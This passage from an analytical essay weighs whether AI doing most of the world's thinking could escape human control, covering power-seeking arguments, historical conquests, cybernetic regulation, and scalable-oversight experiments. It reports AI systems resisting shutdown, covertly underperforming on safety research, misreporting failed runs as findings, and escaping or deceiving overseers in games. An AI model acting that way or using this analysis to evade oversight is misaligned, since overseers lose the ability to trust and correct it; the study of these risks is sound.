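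The count is only as reliable as its two inputs, the computation needed to train the AI and to run each copy. Karnofsky adapted both from a report by Ajeya Cotra, on the assumption that such AI arrives around 2036. If each copy needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, there would be 32 million copies. If training also took only 10²⁸ operations, there would be 320,000. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a newer version of the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a model could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million of them would match 10 to 100 million people, if their work were as good and they didn't have to wait for events in the physical world.

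The number of copies is no longer the most doubtful part of Karnofsky's scenario. Epoch AI's estimate of 33 to 171 million agents, based on chips shipped through 2027, is within a factor of ten of his figure. But those agents can't yet do everything a remote worker does, and his scenario also requires them to coordinate. To explore who would win, he assumes that they coordinate and all want to overthrow humanity. Under that assumption, the AI systems of rival companies and governments wouldn't protect humanity, because they would change sides. Karnofsky adds that warning signs might not help much either, since people in revolutions can quickly start fighting once they see a chance to act together.

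Karnofsky's conclusion is hard to reject if we assume the AI systems would coordinate. Several hundred million skilled people with a common plan to bring down civilization would be a serious threat even if they could only use the internet. AI systems that did not coordinate would be spread across many sides of many human disputes, and their total number would be little help in predicting who would win.

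### Whether AI would want power

In The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accepts that AI will surpass humans in every domain but expects people to remain in charge. He argues that the urge to dominate has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence". The smartest person in a company isn't automatically the boss. People compete for rank because of drives that vary from person to person, and designers needn't give those drives to machines. LeCun would build AI to resemble a brilliant employee with no wish to take over.

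The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that the wish to dominate came from natural selection in one species of primate. The introduction to his *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes his complaint that stories of AI catastrophe project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Ngo partly agrees, but argues that humans succeeded through their relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as their intelligence, so anyone predicting how AI will behave has to explain what would motivate it.

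The usual reply is that an AI could seek power without having a drive to dominate, because power is useful for almost any long-range aim. In Russell's book *Human Compatible*, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, since it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Money, computing power and allies are also useful for almost any goal. Russell thinks that machines could take control while pursuing fixed goals that people had specified badly, and that they would act early to stop people from interfering.

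A simple case shows why this might apply to most aims. Suppose an AI can let people shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If we give each of the ten outcomes a random value, the best one is among the nine in 90% of cases, so 90% of possible aims favour staying on. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more generally that in many decision problems with certain symmetries, the best strategy for most aims keeps many options open.

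Developers don't pick aims at random, however, and they may be able to train AI to accept being switched off. An AI that cares only about answering the current question has little use for money or allies. Even if power is useful to an AI, trying to seize it may not be worthwhile. Suppose an AI would get 90% of what it wants by cooperating with people, 100% by taking over, and nothing if it tried and failed. It should try only if its chance of success is above 90%. If cooperation would get it only 10% of what it wants, a chance above 10% is enough.

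The reply therefore refutes LeCun's suggestion that only a domineering machine could be dangerous. But it doesn't show that AI systems will try to take over. That depends on how much their aims conflict with people's and how likely they are to win. LeCun could still be right if designers can reliably control AI systems' aims. But a government or company that wanted to dominate others could build AI to help it do so.

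### Capability without power

An AI that recommends drugs in a hospital gains power when the hospital lets it order them, though it is no more intelligent than before. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this distinction central to their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They split intelligence into capability and power and predict that people and organisations will mostly stay in control, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who quotes the essay. Wladawsky-Berger also quotes an interview in which Narayanan said that power belongs to an AI system and its environment together, "And that environment is something that we control."

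Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a model could rewrite its own software and still lack permission to move money. They also argue that people can control AI without aligning it, and that doing so doesn't seem particularly hard.

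Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that this is true by definition, because any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people working with AI. Its main counterexample is chess. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a human and a computer, and argued until at least 2017 that they beat the strongest computers. According to the essay, the human had stopped contributing anything in about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people in such teams can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they think chess is unusual because it rewards speed so heavily. The essay answers that AI has also far surpassed people at predicting the shapes of proteins, where speed wasn't the obstacle.

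That objection is strong against the claim about capability but weaker against the one about power. A chess engine whose play no human can improve still can't enter a tournament unless somebody registers it. But Narayanan's "we" covers many companies and governments, each of which may gain by giving its AI more access than its rivals do. People's current control of the environment is a reason to think they could limit AI's power, but it isn't evidence that they will.

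Patel reaches a similar view by looking at who holds power. Physicists don't run the world, and Donald Trump's authority comes from a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. Power comes mostly from getting many people to cooperate, and training AI to write code doesn't teach it to do that. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that powerful people make up for the limits of their intelligence by hiring the physicists. But this also shows that those who do the hardest thinking can work for someone else.

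In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus borrows the military theorist Clausewitz's word "friction" for everything that goes wrong when people carry out a plan, especially because of other people. Vladimir Putin had a state, an army and spies when he invaded Ukraine, but he still failed to achieve his goals, partly because everyone beneath him reported what he wanted to hear. Elkus complains that in stories of AI catastrophe, only the humans suffer from friction. He admits that this doesn't refute the stories. Friction would also hamper people trying to stop an AI, and an AI that could read the original reports might avoid some of Putin's mistakes.

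### The limits of prediction and persuasion

A mastermind has to predict what people will do and persuade them to help. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think human forecasters are already close to the "irreducible error", the error that no forecaster could eliminate, and that teams of experts with fairly simple software can be almost as accurate as possible.

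In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, the blogger Scott Alexander tries to estimate how much forecasting could still improve. On his scale, an average person scores 0 and a perfect forecaster 100. The best AI scores about 30, professional human forecasters 35 and the best human team 40 to 50. Alexander uses the size of earlier advances, such as the move from human to computer chess champions, to estimate possible ceilings for AI of 56, 65 and 85. If a prediction market gave an event a 50% chance and the event then happened, AI at those ceilings would on average have given it a 54%, 56% or 62% chance.

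Even a small edge in forecasting can be worth a lot to someone who uses it often. A casino makes its money at single-zero roulette from an edge of 2.7%. On some subjects, human forecasters also aren't close to the limit of what can be predicted. Superforecasters badly underestimated recent AI progress, while people inside the industry came much closer.

Some limits would hold for any intelligence. Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an article for AI Impacts, discuss chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If the initial error is δ and it grows at a rate λ, a forecast stays within a tolerance Δ for a time

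t = ln(Δ/δ) / λ.

If a forecast's errors double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only ten days. Weather simulations become useless after about ten days for this reason. Heninger and Johnson think that some human behaviour may be unpredictable in the same way, which would make people harder to manipulate precisely over long periods.

One commenter replied that intelligence lets an agent steer events as well as predict them. A good pinball player can't calculate the ball's path but keeps returning it to places where the flippers can reach it. That answers much of the argument from chaos, but an AI that steered people this way would need continual access to them, and they would have repeated chances to notice or push back.

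Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion already looks doubtful. In a 2025 experiment led by Philipp Schoenegger, people took a quiz for money while a chat partner tried to steer their answers. The AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded more often than human persuaders who earned a bonus for success, even when steering people towards wrong answers that cost them money. But the human persuaders weren't trained experts, and persuading someone to give a wrong quiz answer is much easier than persuading a general to hand over an army.

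### Intelligence and success among people

More intelligent people have only a small advantage in income and leadership, which suggests that intelligence doesn't bring power directly. In a 2007 review of studies that followed people over time, Tarmo Strenze found a correlation of about 0.2 between intelligence and later income. Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies combined 151 samples in 2004 and found a correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership after statistical corrections. Squaring these correlations shows that intelligence is associated with about 4% of the variation in income and 7% of the variation in leadership.

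Sweden tested the intelligence of nearly all young men for military service, so researchers can compare its business leaders with everyone else. Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer found that the median chief executive of a large company had scored in the top 17%, but hardly any of the men who scored at least that high went on to run a large company.

These results support LeCun and Patel as far as people are concerned, but people differ from one another much less than AI might come to differ from people. If intelligence varied ten times as much and each extra point still helped equally, its contribution to the variation in income would grow a hundredfold, from 0.04 to 4, while that of everything else stayed at 0.96. The correlation would then be

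√(4 / 4.96) ≈ 0.9.

Nobody knows whether each extra point of intelligence would keep adding the same benefit. The limits on prediction suggest that the benefit would shrink in some fields. Still, a weak correlation between intelligence and power among people is poor evidence that a much larger gap in intelligence would matter little.

Patel, drawing on the economist Garett Jones, writes that a country's average intelligence is strongly tied to how well it does, while a person's own intelligence is only modestly tied to their income. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but Britain, with many people like him, built an empire. Patel concludes that automated companies are more likely to outcompete everyone in the ordinary way than a single AI is to outwit everyone. The data on countries are weak evidence that intelligence causes success, because the samples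 are often poor and because wealth and schooling also raise test scores. Trevithick's case is more useful here because the benefits of his thinking went largely to those who could organise and finance the use of steam.

### Brains or accumulated culture

In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a local fern, but apparently didn't know how to make it safe to live on. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses the case in *The Secret of Our Success* to argue that humans owe their success less to individual cleverness than to knowledge accumulated and passed on over generations. Burke and Wills were as intelligent as anyone else, but they didn't have time to work out the whole method from scratch.

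A comparison with apes supports the same conclusion. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees at problems involving space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning from others. David Chapman overstates the case in *Better without AI* when he says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, until technology began to accumulate a few thousand years ago. People had reached Australia by sea some 50,000 years ago, and many of its large animals disappeared afterwards. But the enormous growth of human power since the industrial revolution surely didn't come from better brains.

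If humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees by crossing a threshold, after which language allowed knowledge to build up, then an AI more intelligent than us needn't be as far above us as we are above chimpanzees. People are also on the same side of that threshold as AI, so they can use what an AI discovers as long as it can explain the result, whereas a chimpanzee can't read an engineering manual.

However, AI may be better than people at accumulating culture. It learns from much of what humanity has written, and a developer can copy a trained model in minutes, while each new human expert takes decades to train. If shared knowledge is what made humans powerful, millions of copies that pooled what they learned could gain a great deal of power even if none of them were a genius. Henrich's argument therefore makes the danger Karnofsky describes more plausible and the chimpanzee comparison less so.

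### Cortés and Pizarro

Small groups have sometimes conquered large ones without being any more intelligent. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and within two and a half years had destroyed the capital of an empire of millions. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 project, argued in a 2020 essay that these cases make an AI takeover more plausible. The conquerors had a tiny fraction of the world's resources, quarrelled among themselves and knew little about the places they attacked. Their advantages in technology and cunning were not overwhelming.

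Historians such as Matthew Restall dispute the story that a handful of adventurers defeated an empire. The Mexica, who ruled the Aztec empire, drove Cortés out of their capital Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed more than half of his men. Smallpox then struck the city and killed the new emperor. When Cortés returned in 1521, he had about 900 Spaniards and an army of allies, especially from Tlaxcala, a state with its own reasons to fight the Mexica. Estimates of the allied force run from tens of thousands to 200,000. If it numbered 75,000, Spaniards made up about 1% of the besiegers.

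Pizarro also arrived at a lucky moment. An epidemic, probably smallpox, had killed the previous emperor, and two of his sons had just fought a civil war. Atahualpa came to meet the Spaniards with thousands of mostly unarmed attendants. Because the empire depended heavily on its ruler, Pizarro could paralyse it by holding him hostage. Ships kept bringing more Spaniards, who found allies among peoples the Incas had conquered. Even so, a great revolt nearly defeated them in 1536, and the last Inca state held out until 1572.

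Disease can't explain all of Kokotajlo's cases. His third is the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean from people who had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. But Albuquerque took harbours, which ships could supply and defend, not a great inland empire. After readers pressed Kokotajlo on how much disease mattered, he added that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption.

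Anyone who studies only famous conquests will also overestimate how often attempts at conquest succeed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led some 300 men into Florida with steel weapons and horses like those of Cortés, and only four of them survived. The famous conquests show that a small force can win when it has better weapons, a divided enemy and a great deal of luck, but they are little help in estimating how likely that is.

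The Spaniards defeated the Mexica without having most of the soldiers or most of the intelligence, which matters for Musk's premise. They had steel, horses and ocean-going ships, and Cortés learned through his interpreter Malintzin which peoples hated the Mexica. The allies supplied nearly all the soldiers, yet most of them ended up under Spanish rule as well. A small minority can evidently direct a much larger force and keep power afterwards. Either an AI or people who command a great many AIs could be that minority.

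### What a majority of the thinking would add

Three advantages explain much of who won in these cases. First, humans can do things that chimpanzees can't even understand, which is a difference in kind. Second, Cortés and his allies fought together while their enemies were divided. Third, the winners had physical resources, such as steel, ships, and the land and industry that now let people decide whether gorillas survive.

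A larger quantity of thinking doesn't create a qualitative gap in intelligence, just as ants' vast numbers don't give them power over people. Millions of AI researchers might discover how to build a mind that far surpasses ours, but the danger would then come from that mind rather than from the number of researchers.

Copies of one model can coordinate more easily than the same number of strangers because they have the same training and may respond to a situation in similar ways. But most of the world's thinking could still be done by models that work for competing owners and have no common aim. Similarly, the people of Mexico far outnumbered Cortés's soldiers but were divided, and many fought on his side.

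Thinking doesn't supply physical means either, since somebody has to connect an AI to bank accounts, factories or weapons. But a very large AI share would probably matter most here, because useful thinking usually has to change something. By the time AI did 99% of that thinking, companies and governments would have given it access to much of what they own. Karnofsky expects them to do so because it is profitable, and thinks the access could extend to large numbers of robots and weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people decide how much access to give, but taking it back becomes harder each time people come to depend on an AI for something essential.

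## Whether people can supervise AI that is more capable and more numerous

Giving AI systems access to money, factories and weapons would be less dangerous if people could monitor and correct the systems. Musk's last premise implies that they couldn't, because people who do 1% of the thinking can't keep up with the other 99%. The best-known theoretical argument for this claim comes from cybernetics.

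### The law of requisite variety

Regulation means keeping something close to a goal while outside events push it away. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) showed that when every disturbance calls for a different response, a regulator can cancel them all only if it has at least as many responses as there are disturbances. He called this the law of requisite variety.

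Suppose the weather can push a room's temperature up or down by as much as 4 degrees, in whole degrees, and the room's air conditioner has three settings: add 3 degrees, do nothing or remove 3 degrees. This is the best it can do:

| Effect of the weather | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air conditioner | +3 | +3 | +3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
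| Distance from target | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

If an air conditioner has three settings and faces nine disturbances, the room can still end up at three different temperatures. In general, if the same response to two different disturbances always gives different results, the number of possible outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. To hold the room at exactly the target temperature, the air conditioner would need nine settings.

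This law looks alarming when applied to AI. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in companies, argues that the variety of agents' behaviour multiplies with their number, tools and freedom to act, while a person's capacity stays the same. It concludes that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". Ashby applied the law to dictators, writing that Hitler's control over Germany "amounted to just 1 man-power, and no more", although people called it total.

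However, the law concerns only the number of responses a regulator has, so a regulator doesn't need to be cleverer than what it regulates. A thermostat, for example, is far simpler than the weather. A regulator can also manage with fewer responses if its goal is less exact. The air conditioner with three settings can't keep the room at exactly the target temperature, but it can always keep it within one degree. Much human oversight has similarly coarse goals, and people don't need to prevent most of the variation in what AI agents do. The owners of a company, for instance, may want it to make money without breaking the law, and not care which of a billion possible sequences of emails achieves that.

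Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that, contrary to a popular version of the law, a regulator doesn't always need as much variety as the disturbances it faces, because some disturbances die out by themselves. A bacterium, for example, can only increase or decrease its random movements, but that is normally enough for it to find food and avoid poisons.

People can also restrict a system so that fewer disturbances arise. An agent that can read a company's accounts but can't make payments has fewer ways to do damage, however capable it is. Chin and colleagues describe how AI has produced more poor scientific papers than moderators can handle. One large open-access archive responded by accepting surveys and position papers in computer science only after peer review. Its moderators now have less to handle, even though they are no more capable. But restrictions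 also block useful work, since an agent that can't make payments can't pay suppliers.

Finally, machines can do most of the regulating. Ashby imagined twenty men who couldn't keep 2,000 rooms at the right temperature by hand, but could by maintaining air conditioners. He also calculated the gain from a thermostat that corrects a water bath 100 times a day. In a year it makes 36,500 choices between heating and cooling, each worth one bit of information. If designing it takes 1,000 bits, its owner gets about 36 times as much regulation as they put in. Whoever sets the target for a perfect regulator controls the outcome completely, without making any of the corrections. Chin and colleagues give the example of a shepherd who controls a flock through a dog without controlling each sheep.

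The law therefore doesn't show that a party with 1% of the thinking must lose control of the rest. But the mechanics can rely on air conditioners because the machines keep to the temperature the mechanics set. If AI does the regulating, somebody has to check that it is pursuing the goal people gave it. Chin and colleagues note that a helper with more variety can cope with more situations but also has more ways to depart from its instructions.

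### Why checking can be easier than doing

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can check in seconds that 83 × 97 is correct. If all AI work were this much easier to check than to do, people could supervise systems far more capable than themselves.

People come closest to supervising more capable AI when it writes mathematical proofs. If a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a small program can check that every step follows from the rules. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*. That is about 880,000 hours of work, or 440 years for one person working full-time, and nobody had to repeat any of it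 to know that the proof was correct.

People still have to check that a proof answers their question. OpenAI's theorem is about a fluid with a smooth outside force. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof that the equations can break down without any outside force. Terence Tao discussed it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. A program can verify both proofs, but somebody has to read the two statements to see that they differ. Later that month, Anthropic published machine-checked results on lattice cryptography, a type of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A panel of cryptographers still had to work out whether the results broke the US standards, and concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that they did not. Even so, reading a theorem and thinking through its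 consequences takes far less work than finding the proof.

Most work can't be checked the way Lean checks mathematical proofs. Programmers can test software only in the cases they think of, and AI may miss some cases too. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models judge a given answer with how well they list every acceptable answer in advance. With their step-by-step reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Opus scored 0.93 to 0.96 at judging. At listing, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower on one type of problem and Opus 0.08 lower, and both did much worse on code. If a list of acceptable answers is incomplete, a test based on it will reject good work. It is also harder to show that a program does nothing harmful than to show that it does something useful, because one demonstration can show that it is useful but can't rule out harm.

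Strategy is harder to check than routine work. Chin and colleagues observe that people can examine an operational decision before, during or just after it takes effect, whereas a strategic decision may be hard to prove wrong even some time later. If a company follows an AI's plan to enter a new market, it never finds out how the rejected plans would have done, and a good plan can fail through bad luck. A supervisor would need to understand the market about as well as the AI does to judge the plan beforehand. Chin and colleagues would let AI set low-level goals if people check them, but would let it only advise on high-level ones.

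Research judgement has the same problem. Epoch AI's researchers noticed when GPT-6 Astra presented its own failed runs as a key finding, presumably because they knew how to run such experiments. A supervisor without that experience might have accepted the report.

Sometimes people can't check an AI's work until they see its results. The payments company Klarna gave much of its customer service to an AI assistant, which held 2.3 million conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for its staff. Chin and colleagues report that service then got much worse in unusual cases, and the company went back to hiring people. Klarna's customers could complain within minutes and the company could reverse its decision, but a mistake in a pension scheme might go unnoticed for decades.

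### Experiments with weaker overseers

Nobody can yet test how people would supervise AI that surpasses them at everything, so researchers use a weaker AI model, or a person with less information, as the overseer. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2, including its mistakes. They measured how much of the gap between the two models GPT-4 recovered:

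(score with weak supervisor − supervisor's score) / (score with correct answers − supervisor's score).

If a supervisor scores 60%, and a stronger model scores 75% after learning from the supervisor's answers and 90% after learning from correct ones, the stronger model has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and up to about 80% when the training also encouraged it to keep confident answers that differed from the supervisor's. But models recovered only about a tenth when predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, a task that companies use in training. These results show that a capable model needn't copy all its supervisor's mistakes, but the models had no reason to deceive their supervisors, so the results don't show whether a weak supervisor could detect deception.

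Debate is meant to guard against deception. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several experiments in which judges did better with debate than when they questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In one of these, by Julian Michael and colleagues in 2023, human judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after questioning one adviser, who often obscured the evidence that mattered. But the debaters and advisers were also people, whose advantage was having read a story that the judge hadn't. Deception would be harder to detect in an AI that could also argue better than the judge.

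The best format may depend on how weak the judge is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of each trying to win. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% compared with debate, but worsened the results of two stronger groups of judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. People supervising far more capable AI would be in the position of the weakest judges. If they used the collaborative format, they would depend on the advisers not agreeing on the same wrong answer.

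The most direct attempt to measure how oversight changes with the gap in ability comes from Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had AI models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving or escaping it, and rated the models with Elo scores, a system from chess. A player who is d points behind wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

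so a player 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. They then related each model's skill at overseeing, and at evading oversight, to its general ability, which they measured by how often people preferred its answers to those of other chatbots. The table gives their estimates of how often oversight would succeed if the opponent were 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Success |
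|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true answer after hearing two opposing arguments | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the player secretly working against the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful change hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The result for debate is much less impressive than it looks beside the others, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time. All four estimates already allow for the best use of a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Such a chain fails if any check fails, so it can extend a method that works well between equally capable models but can't rescue one that doesn't. On a task that favours the overseer enough for it to beat an equally capable opponent 91% of the time, it beats an opponent 400 points ahead half the time. With one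 intermediate model, each of the two checks succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three intermediate models, each check succeeds 85% of the time, but the whole chain succeeds only 52% of the time. If the task favours neither side, adding one intermediate model against the same opponent reduces the chance of success from 9% to 6%.

In three of the four games, greater ability helped the overseer more than its opponent. In Wargames, opponents did about equally well whatever their general ability, so the outcome depended mainly on the overseer's ability. Backdoor Code was the exception, though stronger models there produced working changes more often and were no better at disguising them. This suggests that the choice of task matters as much as the gap in ability. The percentages are less reliable, because Engels and colleagues calculated them from fitted lines, they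 told the models to behave badly, and many of the code changes would have been obvious to a person.

They also calculated what happens when people have to pass the same test again and again. If each new generation of AI has a probability p of escaping control for good, and a new one arrives every τ years, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half is

τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − p).

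With a new generation every year, that is 69 years if p is 1% and under seven years if p is 10%. The formula treats every failure as permanent and every generation as equally dangerous. But people might learn from failures they survive, or p might rise as AI improves.

More recent work suggests that an overseer doesn't have to be one of the most capable models. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tested five AI supervisors that watched other agents at work and intervened when a task was going wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash prevented a net 29.1 points of damage and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, prevented 27.5, a difference too small to rank them. These two also reasoned the longest at each check, writing 5,906 and 8,660 tokens respectively, compared with 1,008 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Longer reasoning may therefore partly make up for less ability, though five supervisors are too few to be sure.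 All the failures came from the three weaker agents in the study, so the study provides little evidence about supervising stronger ones.

### How much work people could check

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that AI will produce more work than people can review long before that work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues found that the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects had risen while human reviewers made fewer comments per line. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

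Some simple arithmetic shows how quickly people could fall behind. Suppose N people check the output of W human-equivalent AI workers, and checking takes a fraction c of the time a person would need to do the work. The share they can check is

N / (c × W).

Ten million full-time checkers could check 10 / (0.1 × 500), or 20%, of the work of 500 million AI workers if each check took a tenth as long as the work itself. The table shows how that share would change after a year of growth in the number of AI workers, and with checks that are ten times faster.

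| Time to check, compared with doing the work | 500 million AI workers | After fivefold growth | After 25-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| A hundredth | 100% | 40% | 8% |

Making checks ten times faster offsets less than nine months of growth at 25-fold a year, or about 17 months at fivefold a year. Hiring more checkers doesn't help for long either. Even if checks took a tenth of the time, checking everything would need 50 million people at first and 1.25 billion after a year of 25-fold growth, more than a third of everyone with a job. Once the human share of working hours had fallen to 1%, all the world's workers could check everything only if they spent no more than 36 seconds on each hour of AI work.

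This also assumes that checkers do their job. In May 2026 Starbucks in South Korea ran a promotion with a slogan that an AI tool had reportedly suggested, and many people took the promotion as mocking the country's pro-democracy movement. According to Chin and colleagues, seven people helped approve the campaign, some without opening the attachments, and someone then added the slogan without sending it for approval. Adding more checkers of that kind would not have prevented this.

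People may also get worse at checking as they rely more on AI. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library understood it less well, and were worse at reading and debugging code, than those who learned without AI. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude did most of a task while a person supervised it and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise and approve work without understanding it.

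### Checking a sample

People need to check only a sample of AI's work, just as tax inspectors audit only some returns. If 3,000 randomly chosen pieces of work contain no serious faults, we can be 95% confident that fewer than one piece in 1,000 has one. This holds whether AI produced a million pieces or a trillion, so a fixed number of checkers can keep estimating the fault rate however fast AI grows. They also learn more from the sample than they would with human workers, because a fault in one copy of a model is probably present in the others.

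But a low rate of faults can still mean a great many of them. If 12.5 billion AI workers each finished one piece of work a day, one fault in 1,000 would mean 12.5 million faulty pieces a day. Sampling is also poor at catching rare events. If people check a random 0.8% of the work, their chance of finding at least one of n faulty pieces is

1 − 0.992ⁿ.

The chance that random checks catch at least one faulty piece of work is 98% when there are 500 faulty pieces and 0.8% when there is only one. Sampling would therefore soon expose a frequent fault but would almost certainly miss a single catastrophic act. People should check every decision they couldn't reverse and sample the rest. That could work if such decisions were rare and easy to recognise, but it would work less well if the harm came from many small decisions that each looked harmless.

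Bodkin and colleagues propose using samples of research to test people's understanding rather than the work itself. Independent auditors would choose an important piece of research and ask the team responsible to explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. For each part of its design and behaviour, at least one team member would need to have a thorough understanding, but nobody would have to explain why the model behaves as it does, since no one in the industry can yet do that reliably. A team that failed would have to pause the project until it had fixed the problem, and repeated failures would block releases.

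The threat of an audit might make people more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more thoroughly. The main drawback would be slower work. A company that let its researchers direct only as much AI work as they could explain would give up much of the benefit of having millions of AI workers, while its rivals might not.

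### AI that checks AI

AI checkers could keep up with the work because their number can grow with it. If checking a task takes a tenth as long as doing it, one AI worker in eleven is enough to check the other ten. People would then handle only the cases the checkers passed on.

Even that could be too many. The supervisors in *ReplayRCA* raised false alarms in 21 of the 149 cases (14%) where the agent they watched went on to succeed. If 500 million AI workers each completed one task a day and checkers raised false alarms at the same rate, there would be about 70 million a day. Ten million people could handle these at seven each. After a year of 25-fold growth, each person would face 175 a day, or about one every three minutes of an eight-hour day. Better checkers would raise fewer false alarms, but checkers that rarely raise the alarm may also miss more faults.

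A more serious danger is that AI checkers will share the faults of the systems they check. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of serious faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same fault only 1% of the time. If they have identical blind spots, both miss it 10% of the time, and the second checker adds nothing. With a correlation of 0.5 between their mistakes, the figure is

0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5%.

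Chin and colleagues warn that widely used models have similar designs and learn from overlapping data, so as society relies on a few systems instead of many people, the same mistakes may be repeated more widely. They cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the market for business access to language models in late 2025. Using AI checkers from different companies would help somewhat. Safeguards that work completely differently, such as the proof checker Lean or a physical limit on what a machine can do, would help more where they apply.

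AI checkers must also be honest. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. A month earlier, OpenAI disclosed in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra had underperformed on some safety research without telling its users. These findings make it risky to assume that a more capable checker will be more dependable, though neither shows that AI can't supervise AI.

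People can test a checker without repeating its work by planting faults and counting how many it finds. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues that companies test the oversight systems they use in AI research this way, to see whether the systems would catch an AI that tried to sabotage an experiment. A checker that misses many planted faults is unfit for the job, but one that finds them all may still miss kinds of faults that nobody thought to plant. This becomes more likely as AI becomes more capable than the people who design the tests.

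This is a reason to extend AI's responsibilities gradually. Chin and colleagues suggest treating AI systems like employees, whom a company can promote, demote or dismiss, and keeping a fallback in case it has to withdraw one. Supervisors could then judge a system by its record on work they can check before giving it work they can't. That record would be weaker evidence of how the system would handle unfamiliar work. Demotion would be possible only while the company could still manage without the system, and supervisors would also need legal authority to remove it.

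## Whether ownership and law keep people in charge once their work is not needed

People often direct others who know more than they do. Most shareholders of a drug company couldn't follow its research, but together they can replace the people who run it. A British prime minister directs about half a million civil servants, many of whom understand their subjects far better than the prime minister does. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments pay their pensions and politicians fear losing their votes. In each case, the people whose aims count do only a tiny share of the thinking.

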